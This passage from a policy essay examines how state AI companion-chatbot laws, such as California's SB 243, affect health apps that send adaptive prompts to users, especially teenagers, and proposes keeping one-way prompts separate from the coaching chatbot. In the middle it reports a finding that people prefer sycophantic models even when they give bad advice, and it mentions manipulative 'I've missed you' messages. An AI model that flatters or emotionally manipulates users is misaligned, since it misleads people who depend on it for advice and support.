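The American laws pose little threat to useful prompts for adults like Marta, but the worry is more serious for teenagers. Many JITAIs serve young people, and a team that adds a conversational coach to such a program could lose the ability to contact its younger users in California. Without notifications, teenagers would have to remember to open the app, which is hardest on the days when support matters most. A 16-year-old with bulimia who hasn't told her parents may not want to ask them to change a setting. ITIF raises a similar privacy concern about laws that would let parents read their children's chats.

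The Future of Privacy Forum notes that all three state laws let people sue. Under SB 243, a successful claimant can recover at least $1,000 per violation. A small health team that can't tell whether its coach legally counts as a companion might drop the prompts rather than risk a lawsuit.

In April, AB 2023 had a narrower rule, which required companies to block children's notifications only during specified hours. That would have stopped messages at midnight but allowed both a walking suggestion and "I've missed you" at four in the afternoon. A ban on all notifications by default is easy to check, whereas Oregon and Washington will have to decide which messages are manipulative. ITIF supports letting parents turn notifications off, so its disagreement with California on this point is mostly about the default. The default matters a great deal because many parents will never open the settings.

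ITIF's defence of flattering chatbots is weaker because it relies on user preference, the kind of measure that leads to the wrong choice of message in Marta's example. It cites the finding that people prefer sycophantic models, even when those models give bad advice, as proof that users enjoy affirming language.

Designers can avoid most of the legal trouble by separating prompts from conversation. Everyone would receive one-way prompts, from approved templates or a tightly limited model, and a coaching chatbot would reply only when a user opens it. This design loses the follow-up messages after a conversation, which Bloom's users liked, but it keeps the prompts outside the companion laws if the prompts and the chatbot really are separate products. A regulator might reasonably treat a single app that does both as one chatbot.

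JCOTS found little evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but it still recommends legislation because the worst cases are so severe. It suggests that lawmakers could exempt products that demonstrate their safeguards in a risk assessment, instead of exempting whole categories such as customer service. A health team could then show that its algorithm learns from step counts and ignores replies, that it caps the number of messages, and that users can stop them with one tap. Someone would have to check those claims, and JCOTS notes that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to do it.
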